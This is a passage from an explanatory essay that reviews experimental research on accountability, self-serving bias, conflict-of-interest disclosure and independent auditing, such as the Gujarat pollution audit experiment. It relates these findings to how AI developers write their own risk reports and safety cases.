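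The gap also took time to appear, so a single laboratory session would not show it. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups did about equally well on early questions, and the outcome group pulled ahead on later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group throughout. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for results are freer to depart from standard practice when it stops working.

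Feedback may, however, account for part of the difference between the groups. Forecasters in the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. Those in the process group learned how each question had turned out but did not get their detailed accuracy scores until the season was over. They therefore had less information about their own mistakes, in addition to being held accountable for something different.

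The tournament also included forecasters with no accountability, who received no feedback on their methods or results. They scored 0.41, much worse than the 0.28 of the outcome-accountable comparison group. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched and that the unaccountable forecasters had no training. The lack of training probably explains little of the difference, because other untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did about as well as the trained ones, but the lack of feedback could explain much more.

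Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations from the process group, compared with 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. Those changes improved the readers' accuracy 85% of the time, whichever group the explanation came from. However, the process group's own forecasts were worse than the outcome group's, which should worry anyone who has to judge a risk report by the quality of its reasoning.

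It is unclear how far the result extends. The forecasters could learn from over 130 questions with definite answers, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well with fewer questions. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such answers, but an AI developer could get some answers to smaller questions, for instance by predicting how often testers will defeat a safeguard and then counting how often they do.

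Outcome accountability also gives people a reason to manipulate the score. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at a cost to the company as a whole. Forecasters could similarly improve their scores by choosing easy questions, and a developer could do so if it decides which of its predictions count.

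### Professionals with different bosses

Most of this research used volunteers whose careers did not depend on their answers. Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) tested staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertisements. Participants first judged 12 advertisements privately, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Some expected to have to justify their predictions, and some received more informative data than others.

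Staff in research and account services, whose supervisors tend to favour numbers, gave the data more weight when they had to justify their predictions. Under the same requirement, creative staff, whose supervisors tend to favour empathy and personal judgment, gave the data less weight. Brown concludes that each group leaned towards the decision-making style its own constituency approved of, and that accountability can therefore make it harder for a mixed group to agree.

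This looks like conformity to a known audience, except that the participants conformed in how they decided rather than in what they concluded. The audience they had in mind also came from their own working lives. An organisation that tells its staff they will have to explain their decisions may not realise whom they expect to answer to. A safety tester at an AI company might think of other safety researchers, while a product manager reading the same results might think of the executive waiting for the launch.

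Accountability had some benefits in the simulation. Participants paid closer attention to the data and, when the data were not very informative, sensibly relied more on their own judgment. But accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, whether or not those predictions were accurate. In Tetlock and Kim's laboratory study, by contrast, accountability reduced overconfidence. Perhaps professionals find their own justifications convincing when they prepare them in their department's usual style.

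### Teaching people about the bias

If accountability is this unreliable, warning people about the bias might work better. In experiments by Lu and colleagues on leniency towards wrongdoers, teaching people about the bias removed it, but accountability did not. In a further study of 641 people, the researchers tried both remedies together and found no evidence of a combined effect.

Accountability has reduced a similar bias, the tendency to judge the moral character of people we like too favourably. In an experiment with 376 people, Bocian and colleagues (2021) found that participants showed this bias unless they had to justify their judgments. In a separate study of 792 people, teaching participants about the bias also greatly weakened it. The researchers suggest that the bias fades when people have to process information more deeply.

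Bocian also worked on the later studies, so a difference between research teams is unlikely to explain the conflicting results on accountability. Perhaps liking someone distorts a quick judgment, which people can correct by thinking again, whereas someone who benefits from a wrong has a reason to judge it leniently and may use the extra thought to find arguments for doing so. This is only a guess, because the two sets of experiments differ in other ways. If it is right, accountability may not reduce bias in self-assessment, where the person judging nearly always has something to gain.

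## People who gain by convincing others

The students in the essay experiments had little to gain by impressing Chris Becker. Many other people who judge their own work benefit if someone else thinks well of it, including job applicants, founders looking for investors, and AI developers, whose safety cases are arguments for approving their models. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. Someone who sincerely believes she is good at her job has no doubts to hide when she says so. If Trivers is right, people who expect to gain by convincing an audience should become less accurate in their private judgments of their work, even before they meet that audience.

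### Fifteen euros for a good impression

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this idea with 288 participants in Munich. Each belonged to an anonymous group of four and took a ten-minute intelligence test. The experimenters then told half of them about short face-to-face interviews in which they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, acting as employers, that they had done well on the test. The other half heard nothing about interviews at this stage.

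Everyone then stated privately how likely they were to be among the top two in their group. They could win €3, under rules that rewarded honesty. After a participant gave a percentage, the computer drew another at random. If the computer's number was higher, she entered a lottery with that percentage chance of winning the prize. If it was lower, she won only if she really was in the top two. Someone who overstated her chances would therefore sometimes miss the lottery when it gave her a better chance of winning.

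Since two of every four people finish in the top two, the average answer should have been 50%. Participants who did not know about the interviews averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade an employer averaged 62.0%. This difference is not statistically significant if one participant in the first group, who answered 5%, is excluded. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

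Participants knew that nobody else in the experiment would see these answers, and inaccurate answers reduced their chance of a prize. They had no reason to exaggerate, so the prospect of persuading someone seems to have changed what they believed.

Schwardmann and van der Weele also used feedback to test whether confidence helps people persuade others. Before the interviews, the computer showed each persuader a coloured ball. A black ball suggested that she was in the top two and a red ball that she was not, but the colour was misleading one time in four. Two people who had done equally well could therefore see different colours, and the one who saw black became more confident by luck. In the interview, each persuader said only one sentence, stating her chance of being in the top two.

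The employers earned more if they judged performance accurately, yet this accidental confidence swayed them. Each percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. Roughly half of this effect came from the number the person stated, and the rest presumably came from her manner. At that rate, the four to six points of confidence that people gained by expecting an interview would raise an employer's estimate by only one or two points.

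### Debaters who believe their assigned side

The Munich participants had no particular experience of persuading people, whereas debaters practise it. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. Organisers announce a motion, randomly assign teams to argue for or against it, and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment is random, the two sides should hold the same beliefs on average unless being assigned a side changes them.

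Just before speaking, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. Accurate answers increased debaters' chances of winning a cash prize.

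Before debaters knew their sides, those who would support the motion and those who would oppose it gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that suited its case. They also differed by 5.9 points on whether the side supporting the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, which their own skill could not affect. The two groups showed no clear difference before the debate in how they divided money between charities.

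These debaters were judging a case they had to argue, which is closer to what the author of a risk report does than rating oneself on an intelligence test. Several things that might have corrected them did not:

- **Hearing the other side.** After an hour of debate, debaters could list more arguments for their opponents, but the gap in factual beliefs was still 5.1 points, and the fall was not statistically significant.
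- **More money for accuracy.** Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect.
- **Experience.** More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much in their confidence in their side.
- **Awareness of the bias.** The competitions' adjudicators, who are experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias about facts and even overestimated it.

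The way debaters prepared was part of the problem. On average, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Debaters apparently did not allow for having looked for arguments on one side.

The effects are moderate, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for facts and for confidence. Averaged over all three measures, they are about a fifth as large as the average effect in the laboratory studies Schwardmann and colleagues use for comparison. The researchers suspect that journals favour striking results and that laboratory studies use cases with plenty of room for bias. The laboratory figures are therefore probably a poor guide to the size of the bias elsewhere.

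### Why Becker had the opposite effect

Students lowered their grades when they expected to face Becker, while the Munich participants raised their estimates when they expected to face employers. The most likely reason is that the employers could reward participants, while Becker had nothing to give the students. Becker could find fault with an essay, so it made sense for students to look for its weaknesses first. The Munich participants could gain €15 from an employer, but only by making a good impression, and thinking about their weaknesses would not help with that.

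Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that participants whose goal was to persuade their peers were more overconfident about their performance than those whose goal was accuracy. The effect was small. Schwardmann and colleagues put it at 0.65 of a correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 31. When participants who expected to persuade others could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that made good news more likely.

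People who gain by convincing others can become overconfident even when their audience wants the truth. Lerner and Tetlock include such an audience among their conditions for self-critical thinking, and the Munich employers met that condition because they earned more by being right. The people these employers interviewed still became overconfident, because their own pay depended on the employers' opinion of them, whether or not that opinion was correct.

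The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich estimates were confidential, while the students may have changed only what they told Becker. None of these experiments varied both the reward for persuasion and whether the judgment was confidential, so the explanation based on rewards remains an inference.

Many real audiences combine the two roles. A regulator, for example, can both find fault with a company's safety argument and allow the company to go ahead. The experiments do not show which prospect would influence the people writing the argument more.

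### Judging before the incentive is known

If knowing which conclusion will benefit them makes people read evidence unfairly, they should read it more fairly before they know. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) with a fictitious lawsuit in which a plaintiff claims $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Two participants, one on each side, read the case file and guess how much a judge awarded the plaintiff after reading the same file. They then try to settle out of court, and both pay legal fees if they delay. If they fail to settle, the judge's award applies.

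Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only afterwards. Among participants who knew their side from the start, plaintiffs expected larger awards than defendants did. According to figures compiled by Schwardmann and colleagues, learning one's side first widened the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions by about $25,500, which is large given that the judge awarded $30,560. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that people who read the file first showed no self-serving bias and settled more effectively.

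Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found largely similar results, but with smaller effects. The effect on predictions of the award fell from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.39, and the effect on views of a fair settlement fell from 1.09 to 0.65. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, which would explain why it matters what people know while they are reading.

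In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy and colleagues found a similar effect of timing among people giving financial advice. They had 900 online workers advise someone else on a choice between assets, one of which earned the adviser a commission. Some learned about the commission before they examined the assets, and others afterwards. According to a summary by Schwardmann and colleagues, the share of advisers who believed that the other person would prefer the commissioned asset differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. Nobody rewarded the advisers for stating this belief accurately, so some of them may have been justifying their advice rather than reporting what they thought.

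Another experiment in the same summary, by Chen and Gesche, avoids this weakness by measuring what advisers chose for themselves. Among 99 participants, a commission for recommending an asset made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it with their own money at stake. This suggests that the commission changed their opinion of the asset as well as their advice.

Even when it works, this remedy removes only the bias that the incentive adds. The Munich participants who had not heard about the interviews still overrated their chances by four to eight points. The remedy is also hard to use outside a laboratory. Babcock and colleagues point out that people in a real accident know from the start whether they will sue or be sued. The staff of an AI company also know which result would suit their employer. But the company could ask an outside specialist to interpret test results before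 telling her whose model produced them.

### Writing the case against oneself

Babcock and colleagues therefore looked for a remedy that works for people who already know their side. They gave the same lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students. The students' results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class, and accurate guesses about the judge's award earned them money or points.

All the students knew their roles before they read the file. After reading it, half of them received a note explaining that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note asked them to think carefully about those weaknesses and list them.

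| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Most of the gap disappeared, and almost every pair settled. The warning in the note probably did not cause this. In earlier research by the same team, telling people about the bias changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Teaching people about a bias did work in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, perhaps because participants also learned how to avoid it.

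Listing weaknesses reduced the gap by about $17,000, but because the experiment was small, the standard errors are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from roughly $3,000 to $31,000. Schwardmann and colleagues knew of only one exact replication among the studies they compared, and it tested the effect of when people learned their role, not of listing weaknesses.

Research on other biases makes the result more believable. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own predictions, and a 1984 experiment in which instructions to "consider the opposite" stopped people from interpreting evidence in a biased way. The trait exercise, in which students wrote down reasons on both sides, is also consistent with the result.

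A smaller gap does not prove the predictions were more accurate. If both sides had predicted $60,000, they would have agreed and both been wrong by nearly $30,000. Babcock and colleagues report how far apart the two predictions were, but not how far each was from the judge's award. Still, both sides had read the same file, so a consistent gap must reflect bias on at least one side. Listing weaknesses removed most of that gap.

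It may also matter that neither the opponent nor the judge saw the lists, because this let the students admit a serious flaw without hurting their case. A company that has to publish the weaknesses in its risk argument has a reason to choose ones it can easily answer. It might be better for its staff to write the list before anyone decides what to publish.

The debaters heard an hour of arguments against their case and remained biased, whereas these students corrected most of their bias by writing a short list. This may be because a debater hears an opponent's argument as something to rebut, while someone listing her own weaknesses has to find arguments she thinks are good. No experiment here compared the two methods directly, and the debaters also had to keep defending their side.

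## Advisers and auditors with conflicts of interest

Listing one's own weaknesses can correct a judgment before anyone else sees it. Disclosure, a more common remedy, leaves the judgment unchanged and warns the reader that the person who made it has a conflict of interest, meaning that their duty to judge honestly conflicts with something they stand to gain. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug whose manufacturer funds her research, and an auditor may need the company he is auditing to hire him again next year. According to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure.

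Unlike publishing the assessment itself, disclosing a conflict tells readers only why they might distrust it. Readers benefit only if they work out how far the conflict has distorted the assessment and correct for it by about that much, and if the disclosure doesn't make the assessor behave worse.

### Advice about jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure meets these conditions. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full. The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either estimators or advisers. Estimators had to estimate the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from a metre away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter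 passed to an estimator.

Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they also benefited from accuracy. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50. Some estimators with a conflicted adviser were told, in large, bold type directly under the advice, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was, while others were not. Advisers also privately wrote down what they thought each jar was worth and could earn up to $2 for being right.

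| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest made their advice worse. Advisers suggested values about $7 above their own private estimates when the conflict was disclosed, compared with about $3 when it was hidden. Estimators who saw the disclosure departed further from the advice, by an average of $7.64 instead of $5.17, but this increase was not statistically significant and was smaller than the increase in the advisers' exaggeration. These estimators were significantly less accurate and earned less, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed significance.

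The jars were worth $18.16 on average, almost exactly the average estimate of the people who saw the warning note. As with the two students' essays, individual errors largely cancelled out in the average. People who saw the note missed the value of a typical jar by $6.69, compared with $5.14 for those who did not.

The average also reveals a flaw in the experiment. Nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could become less accurate. Cain's dissertation reports a second experiment that avoids this problem. The 261 participants were either estimators or advisers, and the estimators judged the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers also had tax valuations and the prices of comparable houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers who had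 to disclose their conflict copied out the disclosure by hand.

The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,138, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394. This time estimators clearly reacted to the warning and took more than twice as much off the advice, but still not enough. Their average estimate rose from $221,209 without disclosure to $229,605 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their earnings fell by over a third, which was probably not due to chance.

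Participants in both experiments were told the true values in the later rounds. This did not visibly help the estimators, but they had only two or three rounds to learn from it. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced people such as institutional investors, who may know how much to discount a particular kind of advice.

### Why a warning can backfire

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low, and others that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and none of the warnings made a significant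 difference. Trust in a particular adviser can also make it harder to discount biased advice. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected.

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the estimator to mark down her advice can raise it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which the adviser feels less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both as ways disclosure can make advice more biased. Both would raise advisers' numbers, so the coin and house experiments cannot be used to distinguish between them.

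Disclosing a conflict of interest may also make people feel pressure to follow advice they trust less. A patient who turns down a treatment just after the doctor has admitted a financial interest in it may seem to be accusing the doctor of dishonesty. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, cite earlier research by their own group in which disclosure reduced trust in advice but increased the pressure to comply with it.

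The evidence that disclosure affects advisers is better than the evidence that it harms the people they advise. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, lists one direct replication of the 2011 paper, by Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. But Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made recipients' estimates higher or less accurate, or that it led recipients to discount the advice more.

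Researchers also disagree about how far these results apply outside the laboratory, where advisers have reputations to protect and may face penalties. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) acknowledges that feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften disclosure's harmful effects in some experiments. It replies that disclosure works best when experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is reasonable, because a patient rarely knows whether her doctor is lying, mistaken or right. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

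### When advisers can refuse the conflict

Sah and Loewenstein tested what happens when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest, which those in the coin and house experiments could not. In their experiments, an adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in. The person she advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within ten.

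In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, all advisers had a conflict. They earned $5 if the other person's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Disclosure again made the advice worse. It averaged 92 dots too high when advisers knew that the other person would learn about their pay, compared with 29 dots when their pay stayed secret. The resulting estimates were 100 dots too high with disclosure and 14 dots too high without it, so in this case disclosure clearly left the people who received the advice worse off.

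In the second experiment, 101 advisers chose between earning $5 if the estimate was accurate, which removed the conflict of interest, and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option was chosen by 63% of advisers when their choice would stay secret and 33% when they would have to disclose it. Advice averaged 62 dots too high in the secret group and 8 dots too high in the disclosure group. The share of people who gave an accurate estimate was 14% in the secret group and 35% in the disclosure group.

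A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. It also included a group who could decide whether to disclose.

| | Secret | Must disclose | May disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Recipients with an accurate estimate | 30% | 51% | 52% |

All the advisers in the voluntary group who turned down the conflict of interest chose to say so, mostly to show that they were trustworthy. The experimenters told recipients when an adviser had chosen to disclose nothing, but in ordinary life people may not notice when an adviser stays silent. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some cinemagoers do not infer that the studio had something to hide.

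In the third experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict gave advice about 145 dots too high whether or not they had to disclose it. Disclosure improved advice overall because fewer advisers accepted the conflict. It had made advisers exaggerate more when they had no choice about the conflict, but it did not do so here. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing requires people to believe that they could not have avoided the conflict. That is plausible, but people who accept a conflict they must disclose probably differ from those who accept one they can keep secret, so comparing the two groups does not show whether the explanation is right.

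There is some evidence of avoidance outside the laboratory. After the District of Columbia made pharmaceutical companies disclose what they spent on marketing, including gifts to doctors, the spending fell between 2007 and 2010. It is unclear whether doctors refused the gifts or companies stopped offering them.

This benefit depends on being able to avoid the conflict of interest. A doctor can refuse a paid holiday, and an outside evaluator can refuse a fee from an AI company. But the company cannot give up its interest in its own model, so disclosing that interest cannot help it improve in the same way.

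### Taking a side and then trying to be impartial

The advisers who exaggerated the house prices seem to have known they were doing so. Advisers' private estimates averaged between $200,500 and $204,000 in every group, with or without a conflict of interest, so the conflict changed their reports but had little effect on their beliefs. Other people with a side to represent do change their beliefs.

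Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, had 112 people negotiate the sale of a company, E-Settle, in groups made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller stated what they thought the company was worth. Their agents then endorsed or criticised these valuations, and recommended the most the buyer should pay and the least the seller should accept.

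The agents also gave the experimenters a private valuation, which neither the buyer nor the seller would see. The experimenters asked them to be as impartial as possible and paid them an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

The buyers' agents privately valued the company at $9.8 million on average, and the sellers' agents at $17.6 million. The two groups had read the same documents and were paid for accuracy, yet their valuations differed by nearly $8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, and the sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $0.89 million, which would explain only about $1 million of the gap.

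Moore and colleagues expected money to increase the bias. Some agents earned a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped their client would reward them with future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their client, did so in their private valuations. But the experiment had only 56 agents across the three payment schemes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

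In a third experiment, the researchers paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave much higher private valuations than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million), and knowing the client better did not significantly widen the gap. The agents also judged their own accuracy poorly. When they could bet on being within $1.5 million of the experts' valuation, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

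Agents gave their private valuations after advising their clients, so they may have wanted to stay consistent with their advice. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that people who have interpreted something from one side's point of view find it hard to set that interpretation aside later. This fits the lawsuit experiments, in which people who read the file before learning their side were less biased.

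One likely reason these agents' beliefs changed when the house advisers' did not is that the value of E-Settle was much more open to interpretation. The house advisers had recent prices for similar houses, which left less room for wishful thinking. The task may also have mattered, since the house advisers only had to write down a number, while the agents had to assess a client's valuation and help the client. No experiment here tested these explanations. If they are right, someone writing an AI risk report is more like the E-Settle agents, because the evidence is often ambiguous and the task is to build a case.

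Professional training does not seem to remove this bias. In their first experiment, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those who imagined working for the company in question approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

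An eight-point difference is modest, but it came from a few words in a questionnaire, with no real client or fee. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Moore and colleagues argue that heavier penalties for fraud will not correct a bias that people do not know they have or whose size they underestimate. They conclude that the only solution may be to eliminate the partisan relationship.

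### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to doing that. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports the readings.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system's safeguards were strong on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.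 Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed four things over two years:

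1. **Selection.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
2. **Payment.** A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the average cost of doing the work and leave a small profit.
3. **Rechecking.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again, at the same places, for a random 20% of the readings. They typically came within two weeks of the auditor.
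4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also measured pollution at a sample of the control plants, without warning the auditors that they might. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

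### False readings and real pollution

In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne dust, and put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. These rechecks show that auditors falsified readings, so the cluster can't be explained by plants cleaning up just enough to comply. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that met the limit without looking too good.

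Across all pollutants, about 56% of the rechecked readings in the control group were within the limit, but auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points higher. Under the new system, this excess was 23 points, or about 80%, smaller. Auditors still misreported some readings, placing 39% of their dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports across the two groups of plants, the firms still reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen and paid them. The difference therefore did not arise simply because better auditors moved to the new system. The firms also had the same staff and training under both arrangements, so lack of skill cannot explain the low readings they gave their own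 clients.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these had the most to fear from an honest report. The threat was credible because about 10% of the plants had lost water or electricity at least once as a punishment in the year before the study. Accurate reports might have had much less effect if the regulator had not been willing to act on them.

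About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year. Submission rates did not differ significantly between the groups, and the results on false readings held up when the researchers adjusted for which plants submitted audits. Duflo and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Which change made the difference?

At every plant under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned, paid centrally, paid a higher fee and rechecked, so the main comparison does not show how much each change contributed to the improvement. In particular, the results do not show whether auditors chosen by their clients would have become honest if someone had checked their work.

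The incentive pay started a year after the rest of the package. Duflo and colleagues report evidence that it improved accuracy further, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the package as a whole because they did not randomly assign which auditors received the incentive pay. Auditors may also have improved in the second year because they had seen how the rechecks worked.

The higher fee alone was probably not enough to stop auditors from inventing readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping it, while the new system paid only about 21,000 more than the old one. With no risk of exposure, the average auditor would have earned more by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings. The fee may have helped by giving auditors a better-paid job to lose. Duflo and colleagues cite a study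 of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, which would weaken the effect of the rechecks. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. An independent auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory costs would still have reason to skip the measurements. This account of the incentives is sensible, but the experiment did not test each part separately.

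### Announcing a conflict, removing it or checking the result

Disclosing a conflict of interest gives readers a reason to doubt an estimate but does not give them a better one. Readers who learned that the engineer's employer wanted good news would still not know how far to raise her 3% estimate of the chance of failure. They might also overcorrect and reject a sound estimate because its author had something to gain. In the experiments, disclosure helped mainly when advisers could avoid conflicts of interest.

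Removing a conflict of interest affects the assessor rather than the reader, but it is harder than it seems. The E-Settle agents on a fixed fee had no financial reason to favour their clients, but still did so because they were acting for one side. In Gujarat, the plants no longer had a say in who audited them or what the auditor was paid, which is a much larger change than adjusting how a client pays. Even an assessor with no conflict can be incompetent or have poor instruments.

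A second measurement can reveal a wrong reading whether the auditor lied, hoped for the best or misread the meter. This requires something to measure and a checker without the same conflict of interest. The Gujarat colleges could sample the same chimney within a couple of weeks, and their certification meant they would never audit these plants for a fee. No such second measurement exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

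Not every result needs to be checked, either. The colleges revisited only a fifth of the readings, but auditors did not know in advance which ones. If they had known, they could have measured those carefully and invented the rest.

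## Compulsory reporting in drug trials, chemical plants and banks

Many laws require organisations to report on themselves without anything like the unannounced rechecks in Gujarat. Researchers have studied how reliable such reports are in heart trials, chemical plants and banks. The rules in these fields differ in what the organisation must disclose, who can check it, how soon an error is found and what consequences it has.

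### Naming the outcome before the result

A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and the width of an artery. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Half of these chance differences favour the drug, so a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome. With 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is about 40%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success without inventing any data. They may not feel that they are cheating, because they can easily find reasons why the successful outcome was the important one all along.

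Registration is meant to prevent this. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which researchers describe a trial and state its primary outcome, the one used to judge whether the treatment worked. They can still report other outcomes, but anyone who looks up the entry can see which one they named as primary.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and all of the later ones had been registered before publication.

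| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, not registered | Published in 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

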